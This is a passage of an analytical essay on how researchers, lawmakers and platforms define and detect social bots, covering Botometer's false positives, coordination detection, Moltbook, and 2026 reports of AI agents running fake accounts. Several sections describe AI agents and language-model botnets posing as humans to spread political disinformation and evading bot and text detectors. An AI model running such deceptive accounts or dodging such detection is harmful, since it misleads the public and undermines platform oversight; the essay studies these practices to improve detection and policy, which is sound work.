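Gorwa and Guilbeault conclude that the distinction between social bots, cyborgs and sockpuppets depends on an "undetermined threshold of automation". In *Exploring social bots* (2024), Lopez-Joya, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues also leave the threshold open. They define a bot as an account that is "automated enough" to produce content or interact with other accounts, and say that a dividing line is difficult to establish. Taken literally, this definition would include an account whose owner schedules one tweet a week, since that is enough automation to produce content. They also compare a lax definition, which covers any account that software controls, with the strict one by Ferrara and colleagues. The two differ over imitation and influence, and neither gives a figure for how much automation is required.

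Accounts can be automated in different ways. Software can write a post, choose when to send it, or decide whom to send it to. A person who schedules a tweet writes it and leaves the timing to a program. The Zurich researchers used language models to write replies and had a person check each one. It isn't obvious which of these accounts is more automated.

The percentage of an account's activity that is automated depends on what is counted. Suppose an account automatically reposts 40 headlines a day and its owner writes two replies by hand. Software makes 95% of the posts, but the owner writes all the original text, and the replies may be the only posts anyone reads.

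Outsiders also usually can't see how much of an account's activity is automated. Chu and colleagues could use the name of the tool that had sent each tweet, which Twitter then displayed. Without that, researchers have to infer automation from behaviour. Gorwa and Guilbeault report that any level of human involvement misled the best academic detectors of the time, and Grimme and colleagues' experiment with partly human-run bots had a similar result. A threshold of, say, 70% automation would be of little use if researchers can't measure the share that accurately.

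Different uses also call for different thresholds. A platform trying to stop spam might worry about an account that is 20% automatic, while a court deciding whether to fine someone should want much stronger evidence. Researchers could still state their cut-off and test how much moving it changes their results. Ng and Carley estimated that bots made up about 20% of the accounts in the discussions they studied, but they relied on a detector's labels, so the figure doesn't correspond to any particular amount of automation.

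### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have more reason than researchers to settle what counts as a bot, because people need to know whether a rule applies to them. California passed a law on bots in 2018 that took effect on 1 July 2019. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 17940* (2018), an automated account counts as a bot if "all or substantially all" of what it does or posts is not the result of a person.

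This definition leaves out imitation and malice, which appear only in a separate section on the offence. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code*, it is illegal to use a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to promote a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot isn't liable. Supporters of the neutral definition recommend separating the definition from the offence in this way. A weather feed and an automated smear campaign both count as bots, but only the smear campaign can break this law.

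The threshold is high, so it probably excludes most cyborgs. A campaign could have volunteers write a fair share of an account's posts and then argue that the account wasn't a bot. The wording is also vague. A commentary from the Association of Business Trial Lawyers (ABTL, 2019) noted that the meaning of "substantially all" and "the result of a person" remained to be determined, and gave semi-automated customer service as an example. "Person" is particularly awkward because the law counts companies as persons, so a company's automatic posts might, read literally, be "the result of a person".

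A 2025 bill would have changed both the law's definition of a bot and its disclosure rule. LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) defined a bot as an automated account or application that "a reasonable person could believe is a human being". Substantially all of its posts or actions also had to be either the work of something other than a person or the output of generative AI. The generative AI clause would help cover accounts like those in the Zurich study, where a person approved text that a model had written. The bill also required every such bot to identify itself when it first communicated with someone, and to answer truthfully if asked, whether or not it was selling anything or seeking votes. Violations would have cost $1,000 each.

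The bill thus brought imitation back into the definition and removed intent from the main duty. Including imitation made sense for a disclosure rule, because people don't need to be told that an hourly weather feed is automatic. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) explains that the 2018 law was mainly a response to deception in commerce and politics, and that generative AI had since led to many more bots. The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it back that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

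The threshold would have mattered even more under the Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act, which Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced in June 2018 but Congress did not pass. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe the bill as requiring social media companies to label all bot accounts. The companies would then have had to decide whether each newsroom feed and each volunteer's profile was a bot.

California's 2018 law is still in force. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), a page on a customer service chatbot law enacted on 28 September 2026, lists the 2018 law under existing law. The page also describes a separate state rule that requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. California therefore regulates online accounts according to how they are run, but its companion chatbot rule depends on whether the chatbot could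 pass for a person.

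## The bot as an autonomous agent

Under California's 2018 law, whether an account is a bot depends on whether a person produced what it posts. Some researchers also consider whether the program decided anything. A script that posts a headline every hour is automated, but its owner made every choice in advance. In a 2017 interview that Grimme and colleagues cite, Emmer included artificial intelligence and the ability to act autonomously on the web in the definition of a social bot.

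The philosopher of information Luciano Floridi has a more exact version of this idea. *Growing Bot Security*, by Douglas Guilbeault, summarizes his three criteria for agency in technology. Interactivity is the ability to interact with an environment. Adaptability is the ability to improve those interactions by following internally generated rules. Autonomy is the ability to develop new rules in response to conditions. A bot that answers questions about the weather is interactive. One that starts posting more jokes because they get more replies than its forecasts is arguably adaptable. An autonomous bot, in Floridi's sense, would have to develop a way of behaving that nobody had programmed into it.

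Programs that pick their own targets and words are worth treating separately from scripts because they may do things their owners didn't expect. Someone who runs a script knows roughly what it will post, so it's easy to hold that person responsible for the posts. An autonomous program may also find a way around a new defence before its owner has noticed the defence.

Requiring autonomy in the definition of a social bot excludes most of the accounts that people were worried about. The nine accounts in the Massachusetts election sent one link to strangers, and purchased followers do almost nothing. Autonomy is also at least as hard to detect from outside as automation.

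### Agency that comes from the platform

Guilbeault thinks bots can be agents without being intelligent. Scholars of rhetoric, drawing on Aristotle, had denied that programs could be agents. In this tradition, a persuasive speaker consciously shapes their character to suit an audience, and the chat programs of the time were bad at basic language, let alone self-awareness. Guilbeault accepts that designers still gave bots only basic scripts, but he argues that the environment had changed.

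On a social network, people also present themselves through ready-made features, such as filling in a profile, displaying how many friends they have, and pressing buttons to like, follow or repost. A program can do these things as well as a person can, and nobody expects to see its body language. The makers of Realboy, a Twitter bot from 2008, said the Turing test was "significantly easier" when each message was a 140-character tweet. Guilbeault also cites research in which Twitter bots often seemed as credible as humans, even to people who knew they were bots.

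Guilbeault's explanation fits early social bots better than a theory of machine intelligence does. James Titus, the bot that won the 2011 contest on Twitter, got hundreds of responses with stock phrases and cat pictures. The explanation also leads to a remedy that doesn't depend on catching bots. Guilbeault suggests that platforms could make popularity scores optional or private, or remove them, since people use them to judge whom to trust.

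Guilbeault also says that social bots satisfy Floridi's criteria for agency "in full", evolving behaviour independently of their designers. That is hard to reconcile with his own statement that they run on basic scripts. A script that uses public data to find people likely to accept a friend request adapts to its surroundings, but a programmer wrote the rule it follows. And if agency comes from profiles and buttons, people and bots get it in the same way, so it can't distinguish them. Guilbeault's argument is about why bots have influence, and it is much less helpful for deciding which accounts are bots.

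### Thirty bots, with people writing for them

Grimme and colleagues tested how much of a social media user's work a program could take over. With the German television station Pro7, they created 30 fake Twitter profiles and ran the same code on all of them. Each profile had its own topics, daily rhythm and way of following people. Within these settings, which included some randomness, the software determined when each profile acted, whom it followed and what it reposted. Half of the bots started as friends of one another, and the other half started with no followers.

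After two days of testing and eight of full operation, the bots had gained about 1,350 followers, or roughly 50 each. The team then had them promote two harmless, humorous hashtags, which briefly reached Germany's top 100 trending topics but did not become a significant trend. With the help of a television documentary, the team then told the followers and the public what the accounts were, which amused some people and angered others.

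People devised the campaign's content and the bots distributed it. Grimme and colleagues say that developing the software took less than two days, and that setting up 30 accounts was more tedious. Getting a program to write intelligent, creative posts for the hashtags would have taken far more effort than everything else combined. Templates produced repetitive text, and the chatbots of 2017 could answer simple questions on a limited subject but couldn't take part in an open discussion. Grimme and colleagues concluded that the effective design that took the least effort was a hybrid, in which software handles the behaviour and people write the content.

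They also rank networks by how much autonomy each account has. Simple bots have little, because a central program makes them all do much the same thing. Hybrids have more, and human troll farms have the most, since each member can decide what to write. Autonomy alone therefore can't define a bot, because by that measure paid human commenters would be the clearest example.

The team also checked its bots with BotOrNot. The 27 accounts that had stayed active scored between 37% and 60%, with an average of 48%. These scores are too close to the middle to identify any one account as a bot. Grimme and colleagues conclude that detectors cannot significantly distinguish hybrid bots from human users. Their comparison with about 1,200 accounts sampled from Twitter supports a weaker claim, because the bots scored significantly higher as a group. The gap might have been wider against accounts known to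 be human, since a random sample of Twitter presumably contains some bots.

Most of the bot software that people could buy or download in the 2010s automated parts of an account and left the rest to the customer. Finished "intelligent" bots were rare. Researchers were often ahead of the products. *AI-Powered Social Bots* (2017) warned that as bots used more AI, their behaviour would become harder to distinguish from that of real users. The forecast was reasonable, but a researcher who had made AI part of the definition in 2017 would have had very few bots to study.

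### When the writing became cheap

Language models removed the obstacle that Grimme and colleagues had described. The Observatory on Social Media's August 2023 post *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* summarizes a study by Yang and Menczer of more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT. The accounts published machine-written posts alongside stolen images, and replied to and reposted one another. They promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites and spread harmful comments.

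Yang and Menczer found that the best classifiers for machine-written text could not tell these accounts from human ones, though the accounts could still be detected by how they coordinated. The German bots' friends, networks and timing, by contrast, had looked like those of ordinary German users, while their language and profiles stood out somewhat. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different tools and Grimme and colleagues thought that slang in the hashtag campaign might explain the language result. But it is consistent with the idea that software used to be worse at imitating human writing than human behavior, and no longer is.

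This botnet used artificial intelligence, but that doesn't make it autonomous. A script can prompt a language model for a tweet about a cryptocurrency site, post the result, and repeat this an hour later. The model writes the words, but somebody has already chosen the subject, schedule and purpose. A program can therefore write fluently while making very few decisions. Emmer's definition requires both intelligence and autonomy, and in 2017 it may have seemed natural to expect that a program with one would have the other.

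Ferrara (2023), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, a survey written when GPT-4 was current, describes how language models affected detection. Early detectors looked for very frequent posting, new accounts, lopsided numbers of followers, and repetitive text. Language models weaken the last of these signals most. Ferrara cites research showing that even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, could produce text that expert annotators had trouble telling from human writing. He recommends looking for coordination across platforms and analyzing images as well as text.

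He also suggests using language-model agents to generate artificial data for training and testing detectors. Researchers would then know exactly which accounts were bots, as Boshmaf and colleagues did. The risk is that detectors would learn to recognize the researchers' bots and miss other people's.

Ferrara describes social bots as software that mimics human behaviour, running on anything from simple scripts to complex AI. Despite the survey's subject, his definition does not require AI. This seems the better choice. The software's intelligence affects how hard a bot is to find, but a definition that required AI would exclude simple bots without making the others any easier to identify.

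### One program, many conversations

For most of the history of bots, an operator who wanted to reach many people had to send them all much the same messages. The Zumabot answered strangers individually, but with prepared replies, and Grimme and colleagues' hybrids repeated a small set of messages written by people.

A language model can write a different reply to each of 10,000 people, one that takes account of what that person has said. The Zurich accounts did this on a small scale, writing a separate argument for each post. A single program can therefore be both a chatbot, as in Turing's test, and a mass sender, as in a spam campaign, and it can use false profiles for both. The separation between chatbots and social media bots that Gorwa and Guilbeault observed in 2018 depended on what programs could do at the time.

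Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network in Israel that Meta believes ran influence campaigns for paying clients. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to the network. Some of them posed as local news outlets, religious organizations or activists in countries including France, Togo and Australia. Clusters of automated accounts commented on these accounts' posts to boost their reach, using an AI company's API to write comments that fitted each post. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

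The children combined two older kinds of bot. They were amplifiers, like Twitter's bots of 2016, which could only repost, but like ELIZA they had to produce a relevant reply to a particular message. A researcher looking for identical text would have had more trouble connecting these accounts, though Meta calls them "lower-sophistication" and still caught them.

Meta sees a shift here from AI as a tool for making content to AI as "infrastructure", with "minimal human intervention per unit of output". That phrase describes how much human labour each message takes, not how much the software decides. From Meta's description, the model chose the words of each comment, while the operators chose the campaigns and designed the tactic.

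### Agents in charge of accounts

In September 2026 The New York Times published an investigation into campaigns that seemed to go further. According to The Jerusalem Post's account, groups in China, Iran and Israel had built AI agents on Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Without constant prompting, hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events. US officials told the Times that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

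An account is close to what Emmer described if a program opened it, named it, wrote its posts and coordinated it with other accounts. People still decided the campaign's purpose, but most definitions of an agent allow that. If the officials are right, the strict definition now has some real examples.

The evidence is uneven, however. Outsiders can check the Iranian campaign most easily, because Meta had reported on a network that closely matches it. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the Times investigation by the website ChinaTechNews, describes accounts that posed as Americans in major cities, posted memes critical of Republicans, tagged journalists and politicians, and had nearly 80,000 followers. Meta reported removing a network of four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that behaved the same way and had 79,400 followers.

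Meta's description of this network refers to "operators" who produced and amplified content, "some of which was AI-generated", and does not mention agents. A few people could run 35 accounts by hand, although the operation may have been larger elsewhere. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) says the tactics were not especially novel. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the network's engagement was "meaningful but limited", and that all its attempts to arrange collaborations with politicians and news outlets had failed.

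The two descriptions could both be accurate, since American officials may have had intelligence that Meta lacked or chose not to publish. But the claim that agents ran the Iranian accounts comes from the Times' sources, and Meta's published findings don't confirm it. Less is known about the Chinese campaign, which officials said had experimented with the same approach.

The Israeli case is the clearest because one of the people responsible confirmed it. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run accounts that discussed Israel's coming election. Some posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, told the Times that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed control of them to autonomous agents, though only about 1,000 were operational. The agents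 commented on posts to boost engagement, but Sellek said they weren't very good at it.

Sellek said that IntelEye doesn't run influence campaigns and was doing defensive research into how people might misuse poorly protected models. He acknowledged that the company should have told the platforms. Anyone who defines social bots by their intent has to decide whether to believe him about the purpose of the research. Under the autonomy definition, the purpose doesn't matter. The accounts qualify because he said that agents controlled them, at least as far as anyone outside the company can tell. Even in this case, the agents did not do everything, since the company bought the accounts.

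Three weeks later, a different network appeared. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by the security firm Alethea, attributes it to Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation. More than 50 fake personas on X each posted once, in waves between 7 and 9 October. More than 1,000 other accounts, most of them created in bulk on 5 October, then quoted those posts without adding any text. Alethea estimates that they produced at least 150,000 quote-posts. By 10 October, X had suspended enough of the accounts that only about 38,000 of the quote-posts were still visible.

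These amplifiers wrote nothing and decided very little. Each posted about once every 14 minutes, fast enough to reach Howard and Kollanyi's threshold of 50 posts a day in less than 12 hours. Anyone who studied Twitter in 2016 would have recognized this kind of account, and these were part of an effort to influence elections in three countries. A definition that required autonomy would include IntelEye's clumsy agents but exclude these accounts, even though Alethea considered the simpler network a continuing threat to the American midterms. The quoted posts drew little genuine engagement, so neither network offers much evidence that its bots changed anyone's mind.

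Other operations mixed the two approaches. Meta describes a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria that used language models to write articles for fake local news sites. One group of accounts then posted identical messages in very quick succession, a sign of scripting. The operators apparently wanted variety in the articles, which readers would look at closely, but saw no need for it in the accounts that spread the links.

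Meta found generative AI in every influence network that it removed and described in the same report, though sometimes only in profile photographs. It maintains that behavioural detection still works, since it identified these networks from their behaviour, technical traces and connections. These cases show that the method can catch networks that use AI, but they don't show how many Meta missed, and it would probably miss an agent that blended in well.

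### Moltbook, where nobody has to pretend

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which post, comment and reply to one another much as people do on Reddit. Nobody has to work out which accounts are automated. People may design, configure and launch the agents, but they don't appear as separate participants in the network of replies. Moltbook is a good test of definitions of a social bot because its accounts are automated but have no human audience.

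Many definitions of a social bot don't cover Moltbook's members. Ferrara and colleagues require a social bot to interact with humans, which excludes agents that only answer other agents. Boshmaf and colleagues require a bot to pass itself off as human, which openly artificial members don't try to do. Grimme and colleagues' broader term also requires communication with a person. Humans do read Moltbook, though, so a post might count as a message to them.

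Ng and Carley's definition easily includes the agents, which are automated, create content on social media, and form relationships there. A definition based on autonomy also includes them, at least in principle. *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026) analyzes 41,300 Moltbook posts with a method that designers use to describe groups of human users. It defines AI agents as autonomous systems that perceive their environment and act to achieve goals, which is nearly Franklin and Graesser's definition from 1996. But a post doesn't show whose goal it serves. If an agent posts an opinion about its own identity, it might have come up with that opinion itself, or its owner might have told it to post one.

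On Social.AI, another platform with artificial members, one person can talk with dozens of agents at once. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026) describes this as simulating a group instead of a conversation between two parties. Grimme and colleagues' definition would count those agents as social bots because a human is on the receiving end, although the same model might run an agent on Moltbook that would not count. Most people would probably find it strange for a program to become a social bot when a person joins, but it is less strange if the term is meant for studying effects on people.

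Researchers have also asked whether the agents behave like a society. In *Structural Divergence Between the Moltbook AI‐Agent Network and Human Social Networks*, Hou and Ji (2026) mapped who replied to whom in hundreds of thousands of replies among tens of thousands of agents. They compared the resulting network with published figures for Reddit and other human networks.

Moltbook had about as many connections as one would expect from human networks of its size, but it differed from them in other ways. Chains of replies linking one agent to another were longer on average than in any of the Reddit networks, and highly connected agents tended to interact with poorly connected ones. Moltbook's clustering coefficient, which measures how often an agent's contacts are also in contact with each other, was higher than in any of the human networks.

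Hou and Ji also compared Moltbook with shuffled copies of itself. In each copy, every agent kept the same number of incoming and outgoing connections, but who was connected to whom changed. A few very active agents therefore could not explain any difference between the real network and the copies. Moltbook divided more clearly into communities than the copies did, and replies between two agents went both ways less often. Almost every pattern of connection among three agents, including closed triangles, was rarer than in the copies.

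That last result is puzzling given the high clustering, since clustering is measured from triangles. Both may be true if the clustering figure is an average over agents. Such an average gives quiet agents as much weight as busy ones, while the busiest agents dominate a count of all triangles. Hou and Ji take the results together as a sign that close local groups coexist with mostly one-way communication, and caution that clustering and reciprocity may not mean the same thing among agents as among people.

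The comparison with humans is also limited. Clustering and path length were compared directly, but the shortage of mutual replies is relative to the shuffled copies. The top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions, but that figure describes Moltbook alone, and attention on human networks is also very unequal. The Reddit networks probably contained some bots as well. Still, earlier studies that Hou and Ji review support the general picture. They found shallow conversations, few reciprocal exchanges and many repeated message templates, and one called the result an "illusion of sociality".

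These findings might mean that agents don't form relationships as people do. They might equally reflect how often the platform prompts agents to act, which posts it shows them, or how their owners set them up. Guilbeault's idea that agency depends on the environment is helpful here because Moltbook's agents differ from Reddit's users in both makeup and surroundings, and a map of replies can't separate the effects of the two. To do that, someone would have to run the same agents on a differently designed site or record what their owners had told them to do.

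## The case against the bot as a unit of study

All the definitions so far assume that researchers can identify individual accounts as bots. Some critics object that most of the accounts researchers have labeled as bots are run by people. Others accept that bots exist but think it matters more whether accounts work together than whether software runs them.

### Are the bots mostly people?

The media researcher Florian Gallwitz and the data journalist Michael Kreil have gone furthest in arguing that researchers mistake people for bots. In *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, a 2019 opinion piece for the German newspaper Tagesspiegel, they wrote that there was no evidence that social bots exist. They set out their case in full in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022).

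Their main target is Botometer, the tool that scores a Twitter account by its resemblance to labelled examples of bots and people. In the kind of study they criticize, researchers collect accounts that discuss some topic, run them through Botometer, choose a threshold, and report the share of accounts above it as the share of bots. For example, *Social Bots’ Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies*, a study of tweets about COVID-19, follows earlier studies in counting every account that scores above 0.5 as a social bot.

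Gallwitz and Kreil call this design circular. The meaning of a score depends on how common bots are, so a researcher has to assume roughly how many there are to choose a threshold, and then uses that threshold to count them.

A researcher who knew how often Botometer mistakes people for bots and bots for people in the population under study could correct the bot count. But finding that out requires checking accounts by hand, and Gallwitz and Kreil complain that most researchers don't do this.

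Keller and Klinger (2019), in *Social Bots in Election Campaigns*, reported that bots rose from 7.1% to 9.9% of the Twitter followers of seven German parties during the 2017 campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil wanted to check some of the accounts themselves but couldn't obtain the list, so they repeated the procedure in May 2019 with the same threshold, 0.76. Botometer flagged 270,572 of 521,991 followers, or 51.8%. Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th one, and examined these 109 for odd timing, automated posting tools and signs of conversation.

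Gallwitz and Kreil found no bots among the accounts Botometer had flagged. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, and they found that any new account with a single tweet got a score close to the maximum. One of the single-tweet accounts belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account. Other flagged accounts had not tweeted for months or years. Botometer may have flagged six more because their owners had sent a tweet through a mobile game that rewards players for advertising it.

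This is strong evidence against the procedure, but weaker evidence about Keller and Klinger's own results. The share of bots had apparently grown fivefold in 20 months, so the two studies probably flagged quite different accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil also conclude that the best guess for the number of bots following the parties is zero, but a sample of 109 accounts is too small to support that. Finding no bots among 109 flagged accounts is compatible with up to about 2.7% of all flagged accounts, or some 7,000, being bots. Gallwitz and Kreil also didn't check any of the accounts that Botometer had rated as human.

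Gallwitz and Kreil's other check avoids the first problem because they had the original list. Adam Dunn and colleagues, who had found that bots played only a limited role in spreading criticism of vaccines on Twitter, gave them the 197,971 accounts they had counted as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil checked 132 accounts, taken at regular intervals from the list. Eleven no longer existed. People ran 116 of the other 121, with no sign of automation. Many used their real names, and Gallwitz and Kreil could confirm who they were. They included a pediatrician in California, a trauma surgeon and a student of public health. At least two accounts were in the study only because the word "vaccinations" appeared in an appeal they had retweeted for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever.

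The remaining five used some automation. One posted research jobs in the Netherlands, and another reposted anything tagged #GreenEnergy. None spread criticism of vaccines. The 11 missing accounts could have been bots that Twitter removed, but even if all of them were, people would still make up 88% of the sample.

Other researchers have had similar results when they checked their own data. Gallwitz and Kreil cite a study of the debate about masks during the pandemic, in which He and colleagues inspected 500 randomly chosen accounts and found no bots, while Botometer had flagged 29.

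### Testing Botometer on known accounts

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer on accounts whose status was mostly easy to establish. The human accounts belonged to 516 members of the German parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. The bots were 928 accounts, mostly English-language and openly labelled as bots, and 27 German-language ones. They added 2,161 accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled by hand. They collected each account's Botometer score every day for three months in 2019.

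Botometer scored a randomly chosen bot from the main list higher than a randomly chosen American politician 93% of the time. With the same bots and German politicians, it did so only 77% of the time. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser take this as a sign that the tool works less well outside English. Another possible reason is that Botometer had been trained on the American politicians' accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil found that it misclassified 47% of Congress members in April 2018 but only 0.4% in May 2019, and they suspect that its developers had added those accounts to the training data in between.

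Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then estimated what a study using Keller and Klinger's threshold would find. They resampled their accounts so that 15% were bots, an estimate of the real share on Twitter. People made up 41% of the accounts above the threshold, and about 80% of the bots fell below it. With the German politicians as the human sample, people made up 76% of the flagged accounts and Botometer missed about 90% of the bots. These rates depend on the assumed 15%, which came from an earlier version of Botometer.

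The scores also changed over time. Over the three months, 27% of the main list of bots scored above the threshold on at least one day and below it on another, as did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. A researcher who ran the same study a week later would have counted somewhat different accounts as bots.

Botometer's developers suggested that some of the German politicians might have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser looked at the 27 politicians who had scored above the threshold and found one who had, by setting her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter automatically. Most of the others were inactive. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser think Botometer can help someone who also investigates each account by hand, but is too uncertain for counting bots at scale.

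### The reply from Botometer's authors

Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) answer critics of this kind, without naming them, in *Botometer 101*, a guide for social scientists. The guide came out some months before Gallwitz and Kreil's paper, but Kreil had been making the argument in talks since 2017. Yang and colleagues say that a score is not the probability that an account is a bot, and that the website switched to a scale of 0 to 5 to discourage people from reading scores that way. They advise researchers who need a threshold to label some of their own accounts by hand and check whether Botometer suits their data before choosing one. Researchers who can't do this should at least try several thresholds, they say.

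They show why with 6,000 tweets, 2,000 about each of two cryptocurrencies and 2,000 about Apple's stock. With a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets. With a threshold of 0.7, Apple had the larger share. A study that used only one threshold would have missed this reversal, which illustrates Gallwitz and Kreil's point.

Yang and colleagues accuse some critics of picking small sets of accounts with high error rates to argue that no detector works or that social bots don't exist. This complaint is reasonable for tests on members of Congress or Nobel laureates, whose accounts are unusual. It doesn't apply to the vaccine accounts, which Gallwitz and Kreil drew at regular intervals from all the accounts that Dunn and colleagues had flagged.

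The defence that researchers misused the scores is only partly convincing. The guide lists Keller and Klinger's study among those that "identified interference of social bots" in elections. It also calls Botometer "extensively validated in the field" and cites the same study as an example of its use. It describes 0.5 as the most common threshold, and two of its three examples are papers that one or more of the guide's authors co-wrote, though one of those two also tested other thresholds. Later researchers adopted the convention more readily than the caution. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, another study of the pandemic on Twitter, repeats the remark about 0.5 and counts accounts above a threshold as social bots.

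Yang and colleagues also recommend comparing the whole distribution of scores between groups instead of counting accounts above a threshold. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had already advised against such comparisons, because the distributions for their groups of known humans had different shapes. A topic that attracts more people who rarely tweet, for example, could look more automated than another even if neither had any bots.

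Botometer's developers used the criticism, adding Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's politicians' accounts and bots to the training data for the fourth version. This may well have improved the tool, but it means that scoring those accounts again would no longer be a fair test.

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) do name Gallwitz and Kreil in a longer reply, *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They define a bot as any wholly or partly automated account, and object that Gallwitz and Kreil judged a detector by a different definition, counted automatic news feeds as human, and condemned a whole field after testing one tool.

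The definitions do differ, but that can't explain the results. Counting partly automated accounts as bots raises the total in the vaccine sample from none to five out of 121. In the sample of party followers, adding the accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil describe as posting from another platform or through a game brings the total to about eight out of 109. In both samples, more than nine in ten of the flagged accounts are still people.

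The objection about the field is stronger. Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that "the field of social bot research is fundamentally flawed" and that they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Cresci and colleagues point to studies that led platforms to remove accounts or matched removals that platforms had made independently. The 25,860 false accounts that flooded Russian protest hashtags in 2011 are also hard to explain as real people misclassified as bots, and in 2026 the Israeli company IntelEye admitted to running fake accounts with AI agents. Malicious bots do exist, but Gallwitz and Kreil have shown that an unchecked count of accounts above a Botometer threshold is poor evidence of how many there are.

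Their method relies on a person looking for traces of automation, so it will miss a bot that leaves none. This matters less for accounts they could match to a named person, but it leaves some doubt about the others. In an experiment that Cresci describes, volunteers recognized only 24% of newer bots, compared with 91% of older ones.

### From false accounts to organised ones

Facebook's security staff had different reasons for doubting that bots were the right thing to look for. Weedon, Nuland and Stamos (2017), in *Information Operations and Facebook*, defined "false amplification" as "coordinated activity by inauthentic accounts with the intent of manipulating political discussion". They wrote that people ran most of it by hand, doing work that required language skills and some knowledge of the target country's politics. Some operators received outlines of what to write, which made their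 posts look automated.

Facebook published no data with this claim, so outsiders couldn't check it. It may not have applied to Twitter, where automating an account was much easier. The reasoning was good for 2017 but would be weaker now, since a language model can also write fluently about another country's politics.

The company later settled on the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior". In December 2018, Gleicher (2018), its head of cybersecurity policy, posted a video explaining what the term meant. When Facebook removed two networks from Russia the next month, Gleicher (2019) explained in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia* that it was acting against the accounts for their behaviour, not for what they had posted. The policy was still "somewhat cloaked in mystery" according to *Hoodwinked 2* (2020), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online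 manipulation. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) then defined the term in writing as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at the centre of the operation.

This definition doesn't mention automation. It covers both a room of paid commenters and a script that runs 500 profiles, so Facebook didn't have to work out which it was dealing with before acting. It does require fake accounts, so supporters who organise a campaign under their own names don't qualify. Facebook can often use private records, such as where an account's owner logs in, to judge whether the account is fake, but researchers usually can't.

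### Why detectors turned to groups

Academic bot detection was also shifting from single accounts to groups, for technical reasons. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) classified 236 detectors published since 2010. Early detectors judged each account separately, usually by learning from labelled examples. From about 2012, several teams began looking at many accounts at once for suspicious similarities. In 2018, for the first time, more new detectors analysed groups than single accounts.

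Cresci argues that bots evolved in response to detection. The first bots had few followers and repeated themselves. By 2016 some had stolen photographs, real friends and long stretches of harmless posts, and looked more like people than like older bots. In one comparison, Twitter had removed 60% of the older bots but only 5% of the newer ones. But an operator who wants influence usually needs many accounts, and running them from one place tends to make them alike.

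One system that Cresci describes encodes each account's activity as a string of letters, such as TRRAT for a tweet, two retweets, a reply and another tweet. Two people might easily share a short sequence, but hundreds of accounts that share a very long one probably have a common operator. No single string looks odd, so a detector that examined the accounts separately would miss them.

This was still a way of finding bots. Cresci goes further and recommends that researchers look for suspicious coordination whether or not the accounts are bots, because in his view bots, human trolls and volunteers who join in were becoming too hard to tell apart.

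### How a coordination study works

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general procedure for detecting coordinated accounts without labelled bots. The procedure assumes that ordinary users act largely independently, so a surprising lack of independence suggests that somebody is organising the accounts.

Researchers first guess what traces an organiser would leave, such as links, images, sequences of hashtags or posting times. They list which accounts share which traces, connect pairs of accounts with traces in common, and weight each connection by how much the two share. They then discard the weak connections. Accounts that remain connected form a cluster, and someone reads the cluster's posts to decide what it is.

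Suppose four accounts have each posted five pictures about a protest.

| Account | Pictures posted |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| D | 1, 7, 8, 9, 10 |

A and B have posted six different pictures between them and share four, so their connection has a weight of 4/6, or 0.67. The same is true of A and C, and of B and C. D shares only one of nine pictures, picture 1, with each of the others, which gives a weight of 0.11. If the researchers discard connections below 0.5, D drops out and A, B and C form a cluster. Picture 1 might be a news photograph that thousands of people posted, so a more careful method would give it less weight than a picture few people posted.

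Pacheco and colleagues did this with images from the 2019 Hong Kong protests. An image gets a new web address each time somebody posts it, so they treated two images as the same if their mix of reds, greens and blues matched. They excluded retweets, which copy images automatically, and accounts that had posted fewer than five images.

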